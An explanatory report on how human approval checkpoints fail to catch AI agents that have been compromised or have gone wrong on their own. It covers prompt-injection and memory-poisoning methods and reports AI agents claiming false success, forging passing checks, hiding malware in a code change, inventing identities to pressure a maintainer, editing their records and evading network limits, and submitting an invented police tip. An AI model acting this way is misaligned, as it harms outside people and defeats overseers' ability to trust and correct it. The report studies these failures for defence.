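# Human checkpoints that catch a compromised AI when it reports nothing wrong

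## What a checkpoint can rely on when the AI is compromised

A human checkpoint is a point in a workflow where a person must inspect or approve something before it takes effect. Companies now place checkpoints around AI systems that send messages, edit files and move money. Many of these checkpoints depend on the AI system to show that something is wrong. This fails under silent compromise, when someone has manipulated the system or it has gone wrong on its own, and its reports give no sign of it.

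Most of the systems in question are AI agents, programs built around an AI model, usually a large language model, that take actions in pursuit of a goal as well as answering questions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows as the components around the model. Agents are meant to run without continuous human attention, so a checkpoint may be the only time a person looks at the work. The agencies recommend one wherever an error would be costly, and they want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Consumer products have a simpler version. For example, ChatGPT's agent pauses before it completes a purchase, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*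 (2025) advises users to check carefully at that point that the action looks right.

Suppose an AI assistant reads a company's email and prepares its payments. An invoice for €4,800 arrives from a printing firm. The assistant finds the matching order, fills in a payment form and writes a short summary for a clerk, which lists the payee, amount and order number and reports nothing unusual. The clerk approves the payment, and a payment tool sends the money. If the account number on the form is wrong but the form looks like every other form, the clerk faces a silent corruption, which is a wrong change that looks like normal output.

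### How the agent comes to report success

Prompt injection is text in material an AI reads, such as an email or a web page, that the AI follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that current agent designs generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and the data for the task into a single input, with no clear separation. An attacker can therefore send the assistant an invoice with an extra paragraph telling it to use a different bank account and to describe that account in the summary as the one on file, so that the summary looks ordinary to the clerk.

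A prompt injection need not look like an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 email that posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and told the assistant it had full authorization to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". It worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text as malicious or ordinary usually miss messages this well developed, because they have to detect a lie, often without the context to do so. A low success rate for known attacks is also weak evidence that a model will resist new ones. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for a model released in October 2024, the success rate rose from 11% to 81%. That model is long out of date, but attackers can adapt to newer ones too.

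Many assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next, and an attacker can poison this memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single hostile entry can influence an agent's behaviour long afterwards. Suppose the payment assistant read a document in March and stored a false note that the printing firm had changed banks. In June a genuine invoice arrives, and the assistant pays the wrong account. Nothing in the June email is suspicious, so a clerk who reads it as well as the summary may still find no fault.

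Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested each stage of this kind of attack: whether the assistant stored the fabricated memory, retrieved it later and acted on it. Storage succeeded up to 99.8% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 95% on Kimi-K2.6. When the assistant retrieved the false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of evaluations, depending on the model. The full attack succeeds less often because retrieval can fail. Outside the laboratory, Microsoft (2026) observed numerous attempts to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories through links that fill in a prompt when clicked. In Microsoft's illustration, a button on a web page left an assistant with the lasting belief that one cloud provider was the best choice for enterprise investments.

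A tampered tool can cause harm that the AI does not report, even when the model and its instructions are sound. In September 2025 the security company Koi described a malicious package called postmark-mcp, which let AI assistants send email. The package impersonated the email company Postmark. According to Postmark, the attacker built trust over 15 versions, then added code that secretly copied emails to an outside server. The assistant could not see the copying and received a confirmation each time it sent a message. A payment tool with a similar fault could accept the correct account number, send the money elsewhere and return a confirmation. A clerk who checked the payment form carefully would still miss the change, because it happens after the approval.

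Audit logs may not reveal the compromise either. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool connected to a procurement agent, inherits the agent's excessive permissions, and uses them to modify contracts and approve payments. The log looks legitimate because every action runs under a trusted identity.

An AI can also misreport its work by mistake, without any attacker. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages with the state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In one example, an agent announced a $686 refund that was not in the database. Advani calls this false success and found it in 616 conversations, about 6% of the total. Among failed conversations, the share was 45% for airline tasks and 48% for retail. By model, it ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2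 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering. That model's reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, without a check of whether it had.

### The limit on a checkpoint that reads the agent's account

In all four situations, the clerk receives a summary that gives no warning. The central problem is that when a checkpoint reads only the AI's own account, that account limits its catch rate. The catch rate is the share of bad items that a check stops or reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of good items that it stops or reports.

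The limit can be written down. Let *s* be the share of bad payments whose summaries look exactly like the summaries of good ones, and let *f* be the clerk's false alarm rate. The clerk has no means of telling these bad payments from good ones, and so stops them at the same rate, *f*. Even a clerk who stops every other bad payment cannot exceed

catch rate = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *f*.

If 90% of bad payments come with a normal-looking summary and the false alarm rate is 2%, the clerk can catch at most 10% + 1.8%, or 11.8%, of bad payments. More training or more time per payment will not raise this limit. An attacker who controls the wording of the summary can push the share that look normal, *s*, towards 100%. The limit then falls towards the false alarm rate, *f*, which the clerk could match by stopping payments at random at that same rate.

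Advani gave the conversation records to five AI models acting as judges and measured how well they separated false successes from real ones, using AUROC. This is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best result was 0.64, and supplying the full task specification did not improve it. The judges did even worse at separating false successes from failures that the agent had openly admitted. Both kinds of conversation had failed, but the judges consistently rated the admitted failures as more suspicious because they treated confident closing language as evidence that the task was complete.

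A simple statistical classifier, trained on word patterns in conversations with known outcomes, reached 0.83, so the records contained information that the judges missed. But those patterns were accidental by-products of honest error. In a preliminary test, Advani took conversations in which the agent had admitted failure and rewrote the closing message in a confident style. This changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in roughly 20–25% of cases. An attacker has good reason to do the same rewriting, so a detector that works on mistakes may be much less effective against manipulation.

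The formula also assumes an ideal reader, but people show automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output with too little checking. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on that year's International AI Safety Report, includes in its definition trust that persists despite contradictions. A clerk who has approved 300 correct summaries may well approve the next one even if it plainly shows a mismatched account number.

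The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the rule from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The article doesn't specify what evidence an overseer should have besides the system's output, except for remote biometric identification, where two people must generally verify each match separately.

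### Signals from outside the account

That evidence can come from four other sources. A tripwire is a condition, monitored from outside the AI, that automatically raises an alarm when met, such as any payment to an account the company has never used. A canary is a planted item, such as a fake password, that no legitimate work should use, so any use of it signals trouble. A provenance display shows the reviewer where a piece of information came from and what has happened to it since, for instance that the account number came from this morning's email rather than the supplier register. An independent channel is a way to get evidence about the AI's work that neither the AI nor anyone who has manipulated it can alter, such as a phone call to the supplier on a number the company already had.

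Software testing suggests that outside evidence can expose errors an agent misses. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software-engineering agents overlooked their own error in their reasoning in 76% of cases, yet solved 72% of their tasks because a failing test or an error message exposed the mistake. Agents that operate a computer through its screen usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks, since they got less feedback and had no comparable way to confirm a fix. Advani found something similar in telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently and false success made up only 3% of failures. Advani treats the link as a hypothesis because it rests on one such setting with 15 cases.

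Outside evidence is reliable only to the extent that the agent can't tamper with it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* also describes agents that forged a passing check, and one run that was scored as solved even though the agent had killed the process recording its session. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents where they can't write to logs, and using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system records.

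Independence matters more than the number of checks. Suppose a clerk and a manager each miss 20% of bad payments. Out of 1,000 bad payments, the clerk lets 200 through. If the manager examines those 200 against separate records, and the manager's misses have nothing to do with the clerk's, 40 get past both of them:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%.

If the manager reads the clerk's summary instead, it will show no sign of a fault in the 200 payments that deceived the clerk, so the manager will pass nearly all of them and the pair may miss close to 20%. The correct calculation multiplies the clerk's miss rate by the manager's miss rate on the payments the clerk missed, and the manager's rate on those payments can be as high as 100%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which two checks fail together because both depend on the same thing.

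A second AI model adds less protection if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests redundant agents that validate each other's outputs, but two agents that read the same injected email may well make the same mistake. In a mild example from Advani's data, the word-pattern classifier and the best AI judge scored the same conversations. Their scores correlated at 0.41, and combining them raised the AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.855.

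### Why most alarms are false

Even a good independent check runs into the rarity of what it looks for. Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 is bad, the catch rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 2%. Among 100,000 payments, 100 are bad and the check catches 90 of them. It also stops 2% of the 99,900 good payments, which is 1,998. The share of alarms that are real is

90 / (90 + 1,998) = 0.043, or about 4%.

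If each alarm takes a clerk ten minutes to resolve, stopping each bad payment takes almost four hours of work. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%. These figures don't include any effect that the rarity of bad payments has on the clerk's attention.

Test results can understate the share of alarms that will be false in ordinary work, because test collections usually contain far more bad cases. Advani's classifier caught 72% of false successes when it flagged a tenth of conversations for human review, and half of its alarms were real. But about 7% of the conversations in that test were false successes. If only 1 in 1,000 were, the same catch rate and false alarm rate would mean that roughly 1.3% of alarms were real. Checks that compare records directly are less prone to this problem than checks that judge wording. If the company compares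 the account number on each payment form with its own supplier register, good payments raise an alarm only when a supplier has changed banks or the register is out of date.

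## Two incidents of 2026: a malicious code change and a false police tip

In July 2026, AI agents in two tests acted against real people on the live internet, and people found out by means other than the agents' own reports. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and the project's maintainer refused it. The other sent police an invented tip about a real killing, and nobody noticed for more than two months. Both agents went wrong on their own while working on a task, without an attacker hijacking them.

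### The malicious code change

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what advanced AI models can do, describes a test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated computer network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the models differed from the public versions. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

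In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a change to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Anyone can propose a change, but a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, must approve it before it takes effect. This approval is a human checkpoint. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that the agent hid its malicious code behind a legitimate bug fix, so the change looked useful. The agent also researched the maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press for approval. A maintainer could easily mistake their comments for independent opinions.

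Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the change contained a program for installing malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which cites Reuters. AISI's report, which names nobody, describes a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. After this public challenge, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and used a second account to discredit Demir, but the maintainer still refused the change. The agent could rewrite its own comments and invent supporters, but anyone who examined the code did not have to trust either.

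AISI found out separately. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and quickly found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Demir's warning must have come before that shutdown, since the agent was still running and able to respond to it. But AISI attributes its discovery to the network alert, so the project's checkpoint protected the project without making AISI aware that one of its agents was attacking people.

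The network alert exposed the agent's behaviour, although AISI had not designed it for this purpose. AISI says that its general monitoring picked up the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring built to watch the test live could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might not have set off the alert. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls. It credits human review and caution with preventing the worst outcomes, but warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

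The test also gave reason to doubt that agents will check one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them.

### What the agent's own account would have shown

AISI's report mentions no warning from the agent. The record of its activity contained the evidence, since staff found the malicious change soon after they looked. But someone who relied on the agent's explanations could have been reassured, because it described the people it was targeting as "personas", simulated characters in the exercise.

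AISI (2026) returned to this point in an October post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined whether the agent had made a reasonable mistake. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their earlier work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. For each edited summary, they let Mythos 5 continue the task in a simulation and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

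With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

One simple safeguard is to stop an agent and ask whether what it is doing is acceptable. During the incident, an overseer who asked would probably have got a wrong answer, because the agent had none of the added information. With more evidence, the agent would have answered correctly, but it would still have been about to attack.

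Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for its belief. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human developer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning because the model seemed to favour conclusions that let it carry on with its task.

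Such reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident with Mythos 5, in which the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. A checkpoint that reads an agent's written reasoning therefore has the same limit as one that reads its summary, at least when the agent has persuaded itself that its actions are justified. The study has the same weakness, as its researchers acknowledge, because much of its evidence is what the models wrote about themselves.

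The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the July incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and Anthropic's later models in 1% or fewer. Those later models were also much better at recognising that their conduct was being tested, so the researchers can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

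### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers a group of less severe cases, including one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a sensitive form on the Philadelphia police's real website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for public tips about an unsolved homicide.

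Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions from Anthropic's report. They barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

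The message silently corrupted the police's records, since an honest witness might have written much the same thing. A detective who compared it with the web page could have noticed that the page lacked the description, but that would not have settled the matter, because a witness might have heard it elsewhere.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the submission in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives. The spam filter kept a false lead from investigators, but it didn't alert anyone that an AI system had invented evidence in a murder case. A genuine tip wrongly marked as spam would also have gone unnoticed.

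Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates the submission to about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July and says that Anthropic did not know of it until 28 September, 72 days later, when the company found it in its test logs. Anything the model reported when it finished the task alerted no one during that time. The police first learned of the submission from Anthropic on 7 October, nine days after the discovery, and Anthropic published its report on 9 October. The police called the delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable".

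Nobody had to approve the form before the model sent it, so there was no human checkpoint that could have failed. Fortune mentions another incident that comes closer to a checkpoint failure, in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. A checkpoint depends on the agent's good behaviour if the agent has to stop itself, but not if the browser or network holds every form until a person releases it.

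Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

### Time to detection

The table compares such cases by time to detection, the time between a harmful action and the moment someone who can respond learns of it. The times are for the organisation that was running the agent. The table also includes an earlier case from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system during a test.

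| Incident | Time to detection | How the organisation found out |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code change, July 2026 | About three days at most | An alert about unusual network traffic |
| False police tip, July 2026 | 72 days | Anthropic found it in test logs |
| Unauthorised access, January 2026 | About seven months | Staff were gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator |

In the first case, a signal from outside the agent prompted people to look. In the other two, the evidence went unnoticed in stored records until someone examined them. A complete log helps people work out what happened, but it speeds up detection only if a person or a program reads it promptly.

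The measure also gives a rough idea of how much undiscovered damage may exist at any time. If bad actions occur at a steady rate, then

undiscovered bad actions = bad actions per day × average days to detection.

If a company's agents took one bad action a week and detection took 72 days on average, about ten bad actions would be undiscovered on a typical day. If detection took an hour, the average number undiscovered would be 0.006, and on most days there would be none.

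Whether a delay is short enough depends on how quickly the harm becomes permanent. Three days would have been too slow to protect the software project if the maintainer had approved the change on the first day and users had installed it on the second. The maintainer's refusal mattered because it came before the code took effect.

Average detection times are also likely to be too optimistic, because they include only incidents that someone has found. In July, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and the January incident came to light only when staff found that set in August. Until then, any average would have left out the slowest case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and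 Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Blocking an action before it happens avoids the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when models aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly obtain internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier would suit the January case, in which a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. It's less clear that it would have stopped either July incident, because in both the testers had given the agent internet access on purpose.

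### What one refusal says about human review

In the AISI incident, a person stopped a malicious change that its author had disguised and promoted with fake accounts. Human review can therefore succeed even under pressure, but we can infer almost nothing from one success about how often it does. If maintainers caught only 5% of such changes, they would still refuse a single attempt one time in 20. At the usual 95% confidence level, one refusal in one attempt is therefore compatible with any catch rate from 5% to 100%.

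The other unsanctioned actions in AISI's test add little evidence about human review. They included messages to strangers and instructions planted for other AI systems, which no reviewer was responsible for approving. The police tip adds no such evidence, because nobody reviewed it before or after the model sent it.

The setting may also have contributed a good deal to the refusal. The code was public, and a stranger who could recognise malware warned the maintainer. A clerk who approves payments inside a company usually has no such help. The incident also doesn't give a false alarm rate, because it doesn't show how many harmless changes the maintainer would have rejected. Estimating either rate takes many reviewers and a known number of bad items, as in an experiment in which 1,053 people approved or rejected a coding agent's commands.

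## Approving a coding agent's commands: a test with 1,053 people

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and changes software, and much of its work is running commands on a developer's computer. A single command can delete a folder or send a password to an outside server, so many products use a permission prompt, which shows the user the command the agent proposes. The command runs only if the user approves. In its Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), according to Anthropic's documentation.

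This kind of approval is common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed public documentation for 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026 and found it in 15 of them, or 71%. Sixteen systems let users restrict an agent in advance, for example to certain folders, and 14 let users write rules for it. The true counts may be slightly higher, because a system's documentation can omit some of its controls.

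In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode replaces the user's approval prompt with a classifier, a second AI model that reviews commands and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Anthropic supported the change with an experiment on how well people review commands.

### What the testers approved

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

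The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%. With a sample this large, chance would move the figure by only about two percentage points either way. The danger was visible on the screen, so the limit on a checkpoint based on the agent's own account doesn't explain the result. An ideal reader could have caught nearly all of these commands.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many similar prompts. Wang and colleagues note that one request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Placing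 the command at random would reduce this problem but not remove it, since a slow tester might never reach a late position. Anthropic doesn't say how the position was chosen.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That doesn't prove they are careless, because most commands are safe. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. It is more worrying that people in the test, late in a session, rejected only about 5% of dangerous commands, when ordinary users reject about 3% of all prompts. These are different groups of people, but the comparison suggests that whether a tired reviewer rejects a command has little to do with whether it is dangerous.

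Users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to pre-approve some shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. A catch rate measured on people who see a prompt therefore overstates the protection that prompts give in practice, because many commands run without one.

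### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In plan mode, the agent studies the project and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the source files until the user approves it.

Users see a plan once per task, and it describes in ordinary language the work toward a goal they chose, whereas commands come up in the middle of the work and may take technical knowledge to interpret. The difference in rejection rates is good evidence that people engage with plans, but Anthropic did not test whether they notice a dangerous step in one. A user who rejects a plan by picking "No, keep planning" may only want a different design.

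A plan is also the agent's own account of what it will do. A hijacked agent could submit a sensible plan, get it approved and then run something else. Because the plan is approved before the agent acts, it could still serve as a reference record of what was intended, but only if someone compares the later commands with it.

### What a second reviewer adds

Anthropic ran its classifier on the same 1,053 commands and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Its block rate stayed flat regardless of session length. The classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Both blocked 137 commands, and both allowed the remaining 110.

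| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had to get past both the classifier and a person, the two would have caught 937 + 6 = 943, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Part of the reason is that the person and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. The classifier missed 116. If the testers' misses had nothing to do with the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of those:

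116 × 143 / 1,053 = 15.8, or about 16.

They caught 6 (5.2%). Of the 937 commands that the classifier did block, they caught 137 (14.6%). The commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to recognise, as happens in a common-cause failure.

The evidence for this overlap rests on six cases. If every session were an independent trial, a human catch rate this low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If the study repeated a small set, one or two unusually subtle commands could account for most of the classifier's misses and for the low human catch rate on them. The 1,053 sessions would then provide much less information about overlap than 1,053 independent trials.

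The overlap also matters less than the testers' low catch rate. If their misses had been fully independent, the testers and the classifier together would have caught about 953 commands, or 90.5%, which is about ten more than they did. A reviewer who caught 60% of the classifier's misses would have brought the total to about 96%. All these figures assume that a person reads every command. People might pay more attention if the classifier handled the routine commands and they saw only a few difficult ones, but Anthropic did not test that arrangement.

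### The same command can be safe or harmful

One likely shared cause is that both reviewers judge a command from its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, a standard command to delete old build files and rebuild a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so a reviewer who sees only the command can't tell what will be lost. In one project it removes only files that the computer can regenerate, and in another it removes the source code and its history.

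In each of 102 tasks, a harmless-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When Claude Code ran these tasks in auto mode, with an OpenAI model as the classifier, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A stricter AI approver that read the whole conversation reduced that share to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

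Wu and colleagues then gave the approver evidence of what the command did. Their system, Caper, saves the state of the workspace and runs the command in an isolated copy of the environment without network access. It records changed files, attempted connections and reads of protected data such as passwords, and sends the approver a short report. If the approver refuses the command, Caper restores the saved state. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell to 7.8%, and the approver blocked only 1.0% of safe twins. When the approver had to predict a command's effects from the files instead of observing them, it still blocked 61.8% of safe twins.

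No people took part in this test, but a person who reads an ordinary prompt sees the same text and faces the same difficulty. The report of effects is an independent channel as long as the command behaves the same way in the isolated run as it would later. A malicious tool could detect the isolation and avoid doing harm during that run, and neither of the test collections that Wu and colleagues used includes an attacker who tries this.

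### What the classifier receives

According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions other than simple lookups, and the project's file of standing instructions. It does not normally receive the contents of files and web pages that the agent reads, which makes it harder for a hostile web page to influence the classifier directly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the system also removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. This avoids the weakness of monitors that read an agent's reasoning. A separate filter scans incoming material for signs of prompt injection.

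The drawback is that the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. If an agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't check whether the agent found the job's name in a list or made it up. It sees the contents of a script that the agent wrote, because writing it was one of the agent's actions, but not the contents of a script that was already in the project. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes an attack of this kind. A package comes with instructions to fetch some files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them is malicious and steals data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this attack.

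Claude Code approves most reads and most edits inside the project folder without sending them to the classifier, because developers can review edits later in their record of changes. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on tasks where the user's aim was clear but its scope was not, such as a request to clean up old files that didn't say which ones. Of 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the classifier because the agent made the change by editing a project file. Overall, auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Of the actions the classifier did review, it let through 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

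These figures show that the classifier's catch rate depends heavily on how obvious the danger is. They don't contradict the 89%, because they describe deliberately ambiguous tasks and a version of auto mode that Anthropic has since changed. In Anthropic's test from March, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. The fast first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the real cases, but it stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions, so Anthropic added a slower second stage that clears most of the false alarms but lets some additional dangerous actions through.

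In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. This supports one of Wang and colleagues' arguments for keeping people involved, which is that some decisions depend on facts that only the user has and that a more capable model can't supply. The user knows what the request meant, even if they are poor at spotting a dangerous command among 50 harmless ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers use.

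### How far the comparison can be trusted

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the experiment in the article that announced auto mode as the default. The article doesn't include the dangerous commands, so readers can't tell whether they were unrelated to the user's task, which would make them easy to catch for a classifier that compares commands with the user's request. It also doesn't give a false alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer who rejects more of everything will catch more of the dangerous commands too.

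The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose. Some may have assumed that the test environment was safe, which would make an approval reasonable and lower the catch rate. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, which would raise it. We can't tell which effect was larger, so 13.6% is a weak guide to how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

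Anthropic therefore also looked at real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model then rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, meaning harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

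These users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Developers who work on live systems may prefer to approve commands themselves, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm regardless of who reviewed the commands. The flagging may also distort the figures. If Anthropic's systems flag sessions in which the classifier blocked something, the auto mode group will include more sessions where nothing bad happened, which will lower its percentage.

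The gap is also smaller in the flagged sessions than in the experiment. In the experiment, testers let through 86.4% of dangerous commands and the classifier let through 11.0%, a ratio of nearly eight to one. In the flagged sessions, the ratio is about 2.6 to one. The two measures differ in too many ways to expect a match, but ordinary harmful actions are probably harder for a classifier to recognise than the clearly dangerous commands in the experiment.

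Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with the permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation.

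### A browser game with a much higher catch rate

Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed a larger set of human decisions, about 409,000 from over 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats. The average player caught about 66% of these threats, nearly five times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

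The two rates are not comparable. Players knew they were looking for threats, and about a third of the commands were threats. Anthropic's testers did not know what the study measured and encountered one dangerous command in a whole session. People tend to miss a larger share of bad items when such items are rare, an effect best known from airport screening. The games' threats also differed from Anthropic's commands, and players lost points for mistakes.

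Players also caught more threats because they blocked commands so readily. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a routine command that deletes a program's old build files, 45% of the time. A developer who blocked routine commands this often at work would soon find the prompts intolerable.

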